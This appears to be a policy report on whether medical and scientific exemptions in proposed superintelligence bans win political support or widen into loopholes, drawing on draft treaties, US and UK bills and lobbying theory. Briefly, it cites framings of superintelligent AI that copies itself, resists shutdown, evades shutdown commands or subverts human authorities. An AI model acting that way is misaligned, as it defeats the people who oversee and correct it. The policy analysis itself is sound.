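# Exemptions for medical and scientific AI in superintelligence bans: do they win support or grow into loopholes?

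## What a carve-out is and what the dispute is about

Lawmakers and campaign groups in several countries want to ban superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability across most cognitive tasks. Their proposals usually exempt AI for medicine and science. Supporters of this exemption, or carve-out, expect it to win over industry, patient groups and hesitant legislators. Critics expect AI developers to lobby every year to widen it.

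In an invented example, a country bans superintelligence and, because nobody can tell in advance what a very large model will be able to do, also bans any training above a fixed amount of computing. The law makes an exception for medical technology, which a drug company uses to train a huge model that predicts which molecules will attach to proteins in tumour cells. The model can't write, plan or hold a conversation. Patient groups that had been nervous about the ban now back it. A year later, a software company asks the regulator to count its model as a cancer-drug model. The model is good at proposing cancer drugs, but it also writes code, answers legal questions and carries out long projects. If the regulator agrees, it will allow roughly what lawmakers wanted to stop, but if it refuses, some patients might wait longer for a treatment.

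The exception in this story is modelled on a clause in a real draft treaty, which Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US research group. The clause, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, allows carve-outs for medical technology and for "other activities deemed safe".

### The basic terms

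Each bill or treaty draft sets its own legal definition of superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns for a prohibition, defines it as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks, according to Hardin (2026) in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress in September 2026. It would ban any system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity, according to Stan (2026) in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*. President Trump has told his administration to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in US government documents, according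 to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*, so the phrase may now mean any AI there.

Tool AI is AI built to serve a human purpose under human control, as opposed to an autonomous, general replacement for people. Alex Sobel, the British MP who introduced a bill against superintelligence, relied on this contrast in Parliament. He praised what AI can do for science and medicine, then argued that superintelligence would be an entity of its own, able to copy itself and resist shutdown, rather than a tool, as Pinsent Masons reported in *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*.

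A general-purpose model can do many unrelated tasks, whatever product its maker sells it in. A narrow model does one kind of task, such as reading mammograms. "Narrow" describes the range of tasks a model can do, while "tool" describes how it is controlled. A chatbot that a hospital uses only to summarise patients' notes is a tool in that hospital, but it is still a general-purpose model. It would therefore qualify for an exemption based on how a model is used, but not for one based on what a model can do.

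Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Scher and colleagues calculate that sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost around $500,000 in 2025, would take about a week to perform 10²² operations and about two years to perform 10²⁴. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the front of the field in August 2025, took roughly 3 × 10²⁴. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues prohibits new training runs above 10²⁴, and the Sanders–Casar bill would pause work on systems at 10²⁵ or more. Both limits use compute as a stand-in for danger. Scher and colleagues say they would rather set limits by what a finished system can do, but nobody can confidently predict this before training.

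That substitution is why a medical carve-out is needed. A model that only matches molecules to proteins isn't superintelligence under any of these definitions, so a ban on superintelligence alone wouldn't cover it, but a ban on large training runs might.

### Carve-outs and coalition gain

A carve-out is a category of activity that a prohibition leaves lawful. Legislators can create one by writing the ban so that it doesn't cover the activity. Casar described his bill this way when he told reporters that it would not pause all AI systems and spoke of "medical breakthroughs", according to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). A medical model below 10²⁵ operations would escape the pause because of its size. The treaty draft goes further and exempts some activities by name. Its technical body could authorise medical training runs above the 10²⁴ limit, under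 supervision.

Under the treaty draft, anyone who breaks the training limits without authorisation counts as trying to build superintelligence. A developer with a project that large could therefore gain a great deal from an exemption by name, because calling the project "medical" could allow it to run under supervision instead of being presumed an attempt to build superintelligence.

Coalition gain is the support a ban wins because of a carve-out, minus the support it loses because of it. Both can be counted in votes, endorsements or percentage points in a poll, as long as the unit is the same. People who want a strict ban may withdraw their support if they decide the exemption has made the ban ineffective, and firms outside the exempt category may do so because they resent their rivals' privilege. Only those who change their position because of the carve-out count. This excludes a cancer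 charity that would have backed the ban anyway and a chip maker that opposes it with or without the carve-out.

### Four forms of exemption creep

Exemption creep occurs when a carve-out widens after adoption beyond what its drafters intended. It takes four forms, and the software company in the hypothetical case could benefit from any of them.

| Form | What happens | In the cancer-drug case |
|---|---|---|
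| New categories | Legislators or regulators add an activity to the exempt list | Battery chemistry and crop science join medicine |
| Looser readings | The words stay the same, but officials take them to cover more | "Medical technology" comes to include any general model that hospitals use |
| Larger quotas or more waivers | Officials raise a numerical limit or grant exceptions more often | The ceiling for medical training runs rises tenfold |
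| Relabelling | A developer presents a restricted activity under the name of an exempt one | The company trains its general model as before and files it as a drug-discovery project |

New categories and larger quotas tend to leave a public record, such as an amendment or a new number. Looser interpretations may show up only in guidance letters and individual approvals, and an observer might need years of them to notice the gradual change. Relabelling can leave no official trace, because officials have changed nothing.

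One form can also turn into another. A company that openly asks for its general model to count as medical is seeking a looser reading of the exemption. If it hides what the model can do and changes the name on the filing, that is relabelling. If the regulator finds out and approves the next such filing anyway, the relabelling has become a looser reading.

More activity under an unchanged exemption isn't creep. Forty drug companies may train narrow models where two did before, but the exemption still covers the same kinds of work. Changes made before a ban is adopted don't count either. An earlier summary of the American bill, the *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary* from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, covered AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of domains. The bill as introduced covers AI that exceeds human performance across most domains.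 A model that only matches human performance could therefore fall under the earlier wording but not the later one. This change isn't creep because it was made during drafting, before any ban existed.

Technical progress is harder to classify. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a medical exemption with a fixed computing ceiling would, after three years, permit abilities that had required 27 times as much computation at the start, even if its wording stayed the same. This can weaken a ban as much as creep does, but the remedy is different, because the ceiling would have to fall to keep the exemption the same size in practice.

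### Creep or correction

Widening a carve-out is sometimes justified, because it can correct a ban that catches safe activities it wasn't meant to forbid. The treaty's drafters admit that their definition of AI may be too broad, and they say it should not apply to obviously safe systems such as spellcheck or image recognition. An amendment exempting spellcheck would make more activity lawful without weakening the ban.

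Telling the two apart requires knowing what the legislators meant to forbid and whether the newly lawful activity brings superintelligence closer. Spellcheck is an easy case, and so is the software company's general model, which is the sort of system they had in mind. The cases in between are harder. If a biology model ten times over the normal limit turns out to have picked up some ability to plan experiments by itself, it is unclear whether it is still the medical technology that the legislators meant to protect. They may never have agreed among themselves, and may have chosen a vague phrase because it let all of them vote yes.

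In the treaty draft, the head of the technical body rules on such cases by judging which activities are safe. The United States and China, the founding members of the council above that body, can each veto the decision. The Sanders–Casar bill would have a new Department of Artificial Intelligence, with a board of scientific advisers, write the rules and grant approvals. Legislators can also amend a domestic law, and courts may reject the regulator's reading of it.

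These bodies decide what is lawful, but they are poorly placed to judge whether their own decisions to widen an exemption were creep. Officials who grant an exemption and the developer who asked for it will tend to call it a correction, while determined opponents may call every change creep. An outside observer can judge better by comparing the change with the purpose on record when the ban passed, and by checking who supplied the evidence of safety. If all of that evidence came from the applicant, suspicion is reasonable.

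### The two claims

The supporters' position, the support claim, is that a medical and scientific carve-out adds more support for a ban than it loses, so coalition gain is above zero. The critics' position, the growth claim, is that the scope of the carve-out grows after adoption, which weakens the ban.

The claim that exemptions win support is false if AI companies fight the ban with or without the exemption, patient groups turn out not to care much, and supporters of a strict ban stop backing it. The claim that exemptions grow into loopholes is false if their scope holds steady or shrinks. It is also false if the scope grows only through corrections, because the ban then still stops everything it was meant to stop.

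Supporters and critics of an exemption can both be right, because it can win a ban the votes it needs and later become a loophole. In a hypothetical legislature of 100 members, where a bill needs 51 votes, a ban with no exemption would get 46. A medical carve-out brings in nine members and drives off three, a net gain of six, so the bill passes with 52. Over the next five years, the regulator approves one general-purpose model after another as medical technology. The two outcomes may be connected, since the groups that joined because of the exemption now have a stake in it. Formal models of lobbying cover this possibility.

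So proof of creep wouldn't show that the carve-out was a mistake, because without it the bill in the example had only 46 votes and there would have been no ban. A critic would need to argue that a ban with loopholes is worse than none, perhaps because it makes people feel safe when they aren't, or that a stricter bill could have passed a little later. A supporter would need to show that the ban still stops something dangerous after five years of approvals. If the bill had started with 53 votes, it would have passed without the carve-out, and the six extra votes would have been unnecessary.

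### What would count as evidence

The best test of the claim that exemptions win support would be to ask similar groups of people about the same ban, with the exemption for some groups and without it for others. More support for the version with the exemption would be evidence for the claim. So would an organisation that opposed the ban without the exemption, endorsed it with the exemption and gave the exemption as its reason. It would be evidence against the claim if both versions had equal support, or if the exemption lost the ban more supporters than it gained.

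Praise for medical AI from a ban's sponsors is weak evidence that exemptions win support, because it shows only what the sponsors expect to work. ControlAI, the non-profit that drafted Sobel's bill, says in its campaign statement that specialised AIs for science and medicine boost growth and public services. More than 100 British lawmakers have backed its call for regulation, as California Insider reports in *More than 100 UK lawmakers back call for regulations on advanced AI*. Without a comparison statement that omits the line about medicine, we can't tell how many of them backed the call because of it.

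The response to the American bill is slight evidence that reassurance doesn't always win support. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised Sanders and Casar for pushing Congress to act but did not endorse their ban, and its chief executive asked for "a more measured approach". The remarks Roll Call quotes don't mention medicine, so it is unclear whether a firmer medical exemption would have changed his mind.

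Evidence that exemptions grow into loopholes would be a longer exempt list, more waivers, higher ceilings or approvals of general models as medical ones, together with signs that exempt systems were nearing the abilities the ban targets. Evidence against it would be a run of refused applications, a scope that did not change despite years of lobbying, or an exemption that narrowed or lapsed. Bans without exemptions also erode, through repeal or weak enforcement, so blaming the carve-out requires some comparison with bans that had none.

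Nobody can make these observations directly yet, because no country appears to have a superintelligence ban in force. An Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), described the American bill as unlikely to pass Congress. Landes's *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* reports that the Senate and House versions are both in committee. Sobel's bill is a private member's bill, a type that very rarely becomes law in Britain, according to Pinsent Masons. Scher and colleagues accept that there is no political will for their treaty.

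The available evidence is therefore indirect. Theories of lobbying suggest who will organise to widen an exemption, but not how far they will succeed. The texts of proposed bans show what their drafters want to keep lawful, but no official has yet had to apply the wording to a difficult case. Campaign material shows which arguments each side trusts, and polls record opinions about a law whose drawbacks respondents have not yet experienced. Votes on other bans, and the histories of exemptions for nuclear power, medical cannabis and scientific whaling, show how officials acted under real pressure. But inspectors can weigh uranium and count whales, whereas the same AI model may be labelled either medical or general. The conduct of AI firms under existing rules is closer in subject, though those firms are not yet trying to get around a ban on their most ambitious product.

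## How exemptions win support and why they grow

Political scientists and economists have studied for decades how an exemption can help get a rule adopted and why it may widen afterwards, but they have seldom studied the two questions together. Theories of voting and treaty-making explain the first, and theories of lobbying explain the second. Most of these theories came from work on tariffs, trucking and pollution, so applying them to superintelligence takes some guesswork.

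### Winning the deciding votes

A sponsor who is short of votes only has to persuade the members who are closest to changing their minds. Suppose the earlier hypothetical legislature of 100 members needs 60 votes to pass a ban instead of 51, as the US Senate does to end debate on most bills. Without an exemption, 52 members would back the ban. A medical exemption wins over 12 members who were worried about hospitals and drug companies in their districts, and loses 3 who think it ruins the ban. The coalition gain of nine votes brings the total to 61, and the bill passes.

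A wider exemption could reduce support. If the sponsor also exempted materials science and gained two members but lost five, the total would fall to 58 and the bill would fail.

The sponsor could offer the twelve members something else, such as a research laboratory in each district. But an exemption takes nothing from the budget, and it gives all twelve the same respectable reason to vote yes. If the exemption later widens, the harm falls mostly on people who had no part in the deal.

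A majority of 61 is also fragile, because opponents need to win back only two votes. Any two of the twelve could threaten to leave unless the sponsor broadened the exemption further. The political scientists Tim Groseclose and James Snyder argued in 1996 that building a larger majority than the rules require can take fewer concessions overall, because opponents then have to win over more people to break it. A sponsor who followed this advice might start with a broader exemption than is needed to reach the required number of votes.

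### Depth and membership in treaties

Treaties raise a similar problem, except that a state that dislikes the result can refuse to sign. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, define a treaty's depth as how far it makes states depart from what they would otherwise have done. By this measure, a superintelligence ban would be shallow for a country with no large AI companies and very deep for the United States or China. A medical exemption would make the ban shallower for any country that was planning large medical models.

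Downs and his co-authors model two countries that would each charge a 100 percent tariff if they had no agreement. As the agreed tariff cut gets larger, both countries gain more from the treaty, but the temptation to cheat grows faster. A 5 percent cut holds if each country expects cheating to bring two periods of punishment. Even if the punishment lasts forever, the largest cut that holds is about 37 percent. The figures depend on the model's assumptions, but the logic applies to a ban on AI. If a government badly wants large medical models, exempting them removes one of its reasons to cheat, so the rest of the ban may survive with weaker punishments.

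Downs and colleagues suggest that a small group of committed states might agree to more than a large group would. But they say they don't know whether states must choose between a deep treaty and one with many members.

Later work suggests that the answer depends on the design of the treaty. Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, ranks eleven states from most to least willing to cooperate. If all eleven vote on a single policy, they settle on the one the sixth state wants. If only the five most willing states join, they settle on the stricter policy the third wants. This trade-off between broad membership and strict rules disappears in his model when the treaty can set a different level for each state, because admitting a reluctant state no longer loosens the rules for the others. The Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases, for example,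 gave its members different targets.

Gilligan would expect the trade-off in a ban that forbids the same thing to everyone. An exemption written into the common text loosens the ban for every member, including those that never asked for it. Exempting only the reluctant states would avoid this, but their rivals would probably object, since the exempt states could then train models that nobody else could.

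Evidence from real treaties only partly supports the trade-off between strict terms and wide participation. Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues examined more than 200 global environmental treaties in *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?* Fewer countries ratified treaties with specific obligations, but monitoring and enforcement had no significant effect on ratification. Treaties that offered financial or technical assistance attracted more countries. This suggests that a ban's drafters could win members by sharing approved medical AI with them instead of exempting more of it. They acknowledge, however, that the hardest problems may never produce a treaty, and superintelligence could well be one of those problems.

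Combining broad membership with deep cooperation might also be harder in a new ban than in an established one. Chacha and Nussipov argue in *The breadth-depth trade-off and varieties of preferential trade agreements* that large groups of states find deep cooperation difficult in their first agreement because they want such different things. They expect this difficulty to fade in follow-up agreements. If this holds outside trade, drafters might need an exemption to get a first treaty signed and be able to drop it from the next one, though by then the firms using it would have had years to organise.

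### Escape clauses

The best-developed theory of why exceptions help states agree concerns escape clauses in trade treaties, which let a country temporarily suspend a promise without breaking or leaving the treaty. In *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*, Rosendorff and Milner (2001) start from the fact that leaders can't foresee how hard their industries will lobby them. A government might be willing to cut tariffs now but fear that a recession will force it to raise them again. If its only choices in a recession would be to comply or leave the treaty, it may not sign.

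In their model, two countries first bargain over the penalty for using the escape clause and then set their tariffs repeatedly, under political pressures that change at random. A country that uses the clause incurs the penalty and resumes cooperating in the next period. The other country doesn't retaliate, since it may need the clause itself later. The clause also makes the original agreement easier to reach, because neither side is locked into its share of the gains forever.

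If the penalty for using an escape clause is too high, a government under severe pressure will abandon the treaty. If it is too low, governments will use the clause all the time and the treaty will achieve little. Rosendorff and Milner give the example of anti-dumping complaints, which allow a country to protect an industry by accusing foreign firms of unfair pricing. Countries can use these complaints as a substitute for the official escape clause, which usually costs them more because they must compensate their trading partners.

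This theory gives some support to a medical carve-out. A legislator who doesn't know whether a ban will one day block a cancer treatment is like a leader who doesn't know when the next recession will come. Bernauer and colleagues also cite several studies that found more countries ratify treaties with flexible provisions and escape clauses.

But a medical carve-out, unlike an escape clause, is permanent, and a developer normally pays only the cost of applying to use it. Both differences favour the critics. Rosendorff and Milner's model implies that developers would use such an exemption constantly. Suspending a ban on training is also harder to undo than raising a tariff. A government can lower the tariff after a recession, but a model trained during a suspension still exists afterwards, and someone may have copied it.

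Hidden information makes it harder to decide what an exemption should require of those who use it. Bagwell and Staiger (2004), in *Enforcement, Private Political Pressure and the GATT/WTO Escape Clause*, study trade agreements in which only the government itself knows how much political pressure it is under. A regulator handling medical exemptions would have a similar problem, since the developer knows more than the regulator about what a model can do and what it is for. If applying is easy, developers with weak medical reasons will apply alongside those with strong ones.

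### Why lobbying tends to widen exemptions

Once a ban is law, the people who would gain most from a wider exemption are usually easier to organise than those who would lose from it. The economist Mancur Olson gave the classic explanation in 1965. Suppose that widening an exemption would earn four developers $500 million each, and would expose 200 million people to a risk that each would pay $20 to avoid. The change would cost the public $4 billion and earn the developers only $2 billion. But each developer would still have good reason to hire lobbyists, and hardly anyone would spend a week opposing them to save $20.

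This argument also applies to superintelligence, even though people who fear for their lives have far more than $20 at stake. Greater fear makes it easier to recruit campaigners, but many people will still leave the work to others, because one person's letter is unlikely to change the result and everyone gets the same protection whether or not they write.

George Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago, concluded from Olson's work that a compact group of producers will organise better than consumers (ProMarket, 2021). In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), he argued that industries generally acquire regulation for themselves and that it operates mainly for their benefit.

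One of Stigler's tests used the weight limits that American states placed on trucks in the early 1930s. Farmers wanted heavy trucks, but railroads wanted to restrict them, especially on short routes, where trucks were taking their business. The public cared about road damage. Stigler found that states allowed heavier trucks where farms had more of them, where the average rail journey was longer, and where more of the highways had good surfaces. These three factors explained about half of the variation in the limits for four-wheel trucks and about a quarter for six-wheel trucks.

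The results fit the view that officials bend technical rules to favour organised groups, but they also suggest that the public's interest in its roads had some influence. Because the data come from a single period, they can't show whether limits loosened as truckers gained strength, which would be closer to exemption creep.

Stigler's claim was probably too strong. A ProMarket essay marking the article's fiftieth anniversary praises it but uses its most famous line as the main example of overclaiming. Sam Peltzman, Stigler's colleague at Chicago, had already softened the theory in 1976 with a model in which politicians want support from consumers as well as industry, so they rarely give either side everything. Under a medical exemption, officials would keep approving AI models until the alarm among voters outweighed the support from developers. The exemption would then widen more slowly,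 or narrow, after a frightening accident and widen faster again once people stopped paying attention.

The stricter the ban, the more an exemption is worth, because it becomes the only legal way to train a large model. In 1967, the economist Gordon Tullock pointed out that people will spend resources to win a privilege from government, which economists now call rent-seeking. If one exemption is worth $1 billion and five firms have an equal chance of getting it, each could rationally spend up to $200 million on lawyers, lobbyists and friendly research. A ban that developers could easily avoid would attract much less of this spending.

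Medicine also gives developers sympathetic allies. In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle described how Baptists and bootleggers both supported laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. The Baptists gave politicians a moral reason to pass the laws, and the bootleggers profited when legal shops closed. Under a superintelligence ban, patients would supply the moral case for a wider exemption and developers would supply the money. The two groups needn't coordinate, and the patients may be completely sincere. A regulator who turns down a cancer project may have to explain the decision to dying people, whereas turning down a video-game company only disappoints some players. For this reason, a medical exemption is probably harder to keep narrow than most others.

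An exemption can also create its own lobby. The political scientist E. E. Schattschneider observed in the 1930s that new policies create a new politics, which later scholars called policy feedback. Few companies would call themselves makers of exempt medical models before a ban, but five years later there might be dozens, with investors, employees, a trade association, and hospitals that rely on their products. Each time the exemption widened, more companies would join them.

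Developers are likely to seek a wider exemption from the regulator, who can approve models one at a time without a vote, rather than from the legislature. In the earlier vote count, the ban passes with 61 votes, 12 from members who joined because of the exemption and 49 from members who accept it. Of the other 39 members, 36 oppose any ban and 3 left because of the exemption. If the 36 and the 12 all wanted a wider exemption, they would have 48 votes, well short of the 60 they need.

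If the regulator then widened the exemption too far, which it could do without the legislature, narrowing it again would also take 60 votes. The 49 and the 3 together have only 52, as many as the strict ban had at the start, so they would need eight more.

### Companies that would want the exemption kept narrow

Companies that already have an exemption may oppose widening it because they want to keep others out. Stigler predicted that every industry with enough political power would try to control the entry of competitors. He noted that the US Civil Aeronautics Board had not allowed a single new major airline since its creation in 1938.

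He used the same reasoning to explain why the oil industry preferred import quotas to cash. By his figures, the quotas cost American consumers $5 billion a year in higher prices, while $2.5 billion in cash would have been worth as much to the industry. But existing refiners would have had to share a cash subsidy with any new refiners it attracted. Similarly, a drug company with an approved model will have to compete with the largest AI developers if the regulator starts to accept general-purpose models as medical technology.

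Companies that sell substitutes also have a reason to resist an exemption. Stigler gives the example of butter producers, who would like to suppress margarine. Under an AI ban, the equivalent might be contract laboratories whose chemists do by hand what an exempt model would do faster.

Companies with an exemption may also welcome expensive conditions on it. In Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), Peltzman points out that large, established firms can bear the cost of proving a drug safe and effective far more easily than small innovators. Costly safety tests for medical AI might likewise protect the public and keep out small competitors, giving companies that had already passed them two reasons to defend them.

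This resistance would probably change how exemptions grow more than it would stop them from growing. A company with an exemption has little reason to want new categories on the exempt list, but it would gain from a higher ceiling on its own training runs, so it might oppose the first change and lobby for the second. Its opposition would also weaken if the largest general-purpose developers won approval early, because the companies guarding the exemption would then be the ones the ban was meant to restrain.

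Politicians may also extend a privilege to many firms. Under the oil quotas, the smallest refiners could import 11.4 percent of their daily needs and the largest only 3.8 percent, which Stigler took as a sign that small firms have more influence in politics than in the market. A regulator under similar pressure might approve many small developers, even if the first companies to win an exemption objected.

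### How long a carve-out can pay for itself

If a carve-out makes a ban more likely to pass but also makes it weaker every year, its supporters need to know how long the advantage lasts. Let p₁ be the chance that a ban passes with the carve-out and p₀ the chance that it passes without one. Let c be the share of its protection that the ban with the carve-out loses each year, and T the number of years since it passed. If the strict ban stays at full strength, the carve-out leaves more expected protection in year T as long as

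p₁(1 − c)^T > p₀

The left side is the chance of having the weaker ban multiplied by the share of its original protection that remains. For illustration, suppose that p₁ is 25 percent, p₀ is 10 percent and c is 10 percent a year. The weaker ban's expected protection starts at 0.25, compared with 0.10 for the strict ban. It falls to about 0.108 after eight years and drops below the strict ban's after nine, to about 0.097. If the weaker ban loses only 5 percent of its remaining protection each year, it stays ahead for about 18 years.

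Solving for T gives the break-even point in general:

T = ln(p₁/p₀) / −ln(1 − c)

Only the ratio of p₁ to p₀ appears in this formula, so two people who disagree about how likely a ban is can still agree on the break-even point if they agree on how many times likelier the carve-out makes it. The table shows the break-even point for several invented values.

| Chance of passing with carve-out | Chance without | Break-even if 5% is lost each year | Break-even if 10% is lost each year |
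|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 10% | 18 years | 9 years |
| 15% | 10% | 8 years | 4 years |
| 25% | 20% | 4 years | 2 years |
| 5% | 1% | 31 years | 15 years |

The carve-out compares best with a strict ban in the last row, where the strict ban has almost no chance of passing, and worst where the strict ban was nearly as likely to pass as the version with the carve-out.

Some changes to the assumptions would strengthen the supporters' case. A strict ban would probably erode too, through weak enforcement or repeal. If it lost 5 percent a year while the ban with the carve-out lost 10 percent, the break-even point in the first row would move from about 9 years to about 17. The formula also compares protection in a single year. If total protection over time matters more, the carve-out's early lead keeps it ahead for about 22 years instead of 9, at a loss of 10 percent a year. The single-year comparison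 makes more sense if most of the danger lies in the future, when superintelligence has become easier to build.

Other changes would help the critics. If the exemption lets through a fifth of the dangerous projects from the first day, the break-even point at 10 percent falls to between six and seven years. Creep may also be uneven. A regulator might refuse every general-purpose model for six years and then approve one that sets a precedent for all the rest. An average yearly rate would not show that most of the change came from that one approval.

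*A dynamic analysis of international environmental agreements under partial cooperation* models a choice between agreements that are narrow, deep and long-lived and agreements that are broad, shallow and short-lived. An exemption that wins members but later erodes the ban would move it towards the second type. However, the model is about building up a public good, such as limiting climate change, where a partial contribution still helps. That may not be true of a superintelligence ban.

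### If a single breach is enough

The break-even formula treats a ban that stops 60 percent of dangerous projects as 60 percent as good as one that stops them all. This is reasonable for many kinds of harm, such as air pollution, where a law that prevents 60 percent of illegal emissions leaves the air much cleaner. But supporters of a superintelligence ban often fear that a single uncontrolled system could cause a global disaster. If they are right, a ban that stops nine projects out of ten could still fail to prevent that disaster.

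To see how much this matters, suppose that ten developers are each trying to build superintelligence, and that the ban's chance of stopping any one of them falls by 5 percent a year. After two years, that chance is still about 90 percent. If the ten cases are independent, though, the chance of stopping all of them is only 0.9025¹⁰, or about 36 percent. With n developers, the condition becomes

p₁(1 − c)^(nT) > p₀

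The break-even point now comes n times sooner. With ten developers and the same chances of passing as before, it comes after less than two years instead of 18. At a loss of 10 percent a year, it comes after less than one year. It would come later if the developers were similar, since a regulator who can stop one may be able to stop them all.

A comparison of bans with and without an exemption should count only the risk that the exemption adds. Dangers that affect both bans equally, such as a secret laboratory in a country that never signed, do not change the result.

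Supporters could reply that even a temporary delay is valuable. A ban that holds for two years gives researchers two more years to learn how to control superintelligent systems, while a strict ban that never passes gives them no extra time. Supporters could also argue that an exemption may widen a great deal without coming near superintelligence. Fifty approved models that only predict how proteins fold may create no risk of superintelligence, while one badly chosen approval of a general-purpose model could create a large one. On this view, how much an exemption grows each year matters less than whether it ever covers general-purpose models.

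### The missing numbers

Theory can help predict which way p₁ and c are likely to move, but not how large they are. The chance that a bill passes depends on the legislature and the time, and it can change suddenly. A serious AI accident might make a strict ban far more popular, and a sponsor who had already settled for a weak one might regret it. So p₀ should include the chance that a strict ban passes later, over the same period that p₁ covers. It should also allow for the possibility that passing a weak ban now would make legislators less willing to return to the subject.

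The value of c is even harder to estimate. Counting approvals isn't enough, because one dangerous approval may reduce protection more than many harmless ones. Past exemptions in other fields offer rough comparisons, but they are not a random sample. Downs and colleagues illustrate this problem with a school board member who counts wrong notes at concerts. She finds that orchestras with fewer rehearsals make no more mistakes than the others and concludes that rehearsals are useless, without noticing that those orchestras may have switched to easier music.

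The record of past exemptions could mislead in the same way. If legislators grant exemptions mainly where they expect little abuse, the record would make creep look rarer than it would be under a superintelligence ban. If they grant them mainly where industry is too strong to refuse, the record would make creep look more common. A historical rate of 5 percent a year could therefore be too low or too high for AI, and raising it to 10 percent halves the break-even point.

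## What the proposed superintelligence bans allow

Drafters have three ways to keep medical and scientific AI lawful under a superintelligence ban. They can define superintelligence narrowly enough to exclude medical models, set a training compute limit that most such models stay under, or let an official body approve those that exceed the limit. Most of the proposals use more than one of these.

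### Outside the definition

The British bill relies most on its definition. The Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which Alex Sobel introduced in September 2026, defines a system as superintelligent if it can seriously damage national security through its ability to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the relevant human authorities, according to Mondaq (2026), a legal news site. A model that designs antibodies can't do this, so its developer needs no exemption.

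This definition does not depend on a system's purpose. A system able to overpower the authorities would be illegal even if a hospital had built it to cure cancer, so its developer would gain nothing by calling it medical. Officials would still have to judge what a system can do, and a developer might understate its abilities.

*UK ASI Draft Bill* explains that ControlAI, which drafted the bill with the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg, also wants to "monitor and restrict the precursors" to superintelligence. Mondaq describes precursors as resources or inputs that could materially contribute to building superintelligence. A narrow protein model probably wouldn't count as one. The data centre where a university trains that model might, since someone else could use the same chips for a general-purpose system. The university's treatment would depend on whether officials considered what the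 chips could do or how the university was using them.

The Sanders–Casar bill's definition also excludes narrow medical models. An early summary by Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, also covered any system that "can easily be modified to exhibit" the forbidden abilities. That phrase could have applied to a very capable general-purpose model restricted to medical questions, if the restriction was easy to remove. It is missing from the definition in the sponsors' later press release, which appears in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*.

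### Precursors in the American bill

In the American bill, a "precursor" is a trait of an AI system, not an input. The bill defines it as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence, according to the libertarian magazine Reason. It lists six precursors and would ban anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that showed even one. The first is the capacity to automate AI research or greatly accelerate it. Others include evading shutdown commands, carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks and improving the design of nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, according to *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規比照核武級可囚20年*, a report from Hong Kong's HK01.

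Banning the trait concerning biological weapons could directly affect medicine. A model that predicts which mutations let a virus escape the immune system can help a company update a vaccine, but it could also help someone design a more dangerous virus. Because the ban applies to the trait, such a model might be illegal even if it fell far below the bill's computing limit.

The sponsors' press release lists the creation of "never-before-seen viruses" among the dangers of recent AI models, without naming an example. In 2025, researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford University used biology models called Evo to design new viruses that infect bacteria. Doctors might one day use such viruses against antibiotic-resistant infections. A regulator could treat the ability to design them as a step towards a weapon, or could be lenient because these viruses don't infect people.

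As an alternative to destroying a model, the bill would have a new Department of Artificial Intelligence supervise the removal of its dangerous capabilities. A developer might then be able to keep a biology model after making it worse at designing pathogens. This would help most where the dangerous knowledge can be separated from the medical knowledge, but in the vaccine case the two may be almost the same.

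Reason argues that the bill would outlaw the leading general-purpose models already in use, because its sponsors have said that today's models can automate research to build smarter AI. If that reading is correct, a hospital could lose the model behind its note-taking software, even though summarising notes is harmless. But the sponsors said this in a press release, which doesn't settle what the statute means, so the department or a court would have to decide how much of AI research a system must be able to do to "automate" it. If they set that threshold low, the precursor ban would be stricter for hospitals than the ban on superintelligence itself.

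### Under the computing limit

Compute limits appeared in treaty proposals before the current bills. In 2023, Andrea Miotti, who founded ControlAI, and Akash Wasil published *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence*. Its main provision was a ban on developing AI systems above an agreed amount of computing. In a related proposal that year, Miotti, Jason Hausenloy and Claire Dennis proposed that only a single international consortium be allowed to build advanced AI, while others could develop narrow models freely. Because the exception for advanced work applied to an institution, medical researchers would have had to use narrow models or wait for the consortium to share its results.

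Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published a draft treaty with more detailed limits. Under Article IV, anyone may carry out a training run below 10²² operations without asking permission. Between 10²² and 10²⁴, the developer's government must report the run in advance to an international agency. Larger runs are illegal unless the agency makes an exception.

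A lower ceiling of 10²³ operations applies to post-training, which is further training of an existing model. Article II of the If Anyone Builds It draft also counts any new training of a model that predates the treaty as post-training. This prevents a developer from improving an existing general-purpose model with another 10²⁴ operations, but it also restricts a laboratory that wants to retrain an older biology model on new data.

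The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares work, published the fuller agreement by Scher and colleagues in November 2025. It has the same main thresholds, and training runs in the middle band need approval and monitoring. Scher and colleagues accept that the agreement gives up some beneficial abilities. The agreement also restricts research into better AI algorithms where it would bring superintelligence closer. A medical laboratory could therefore have permission for a large training run and still be forbidden to develop or publish a more efficient way of doing it.

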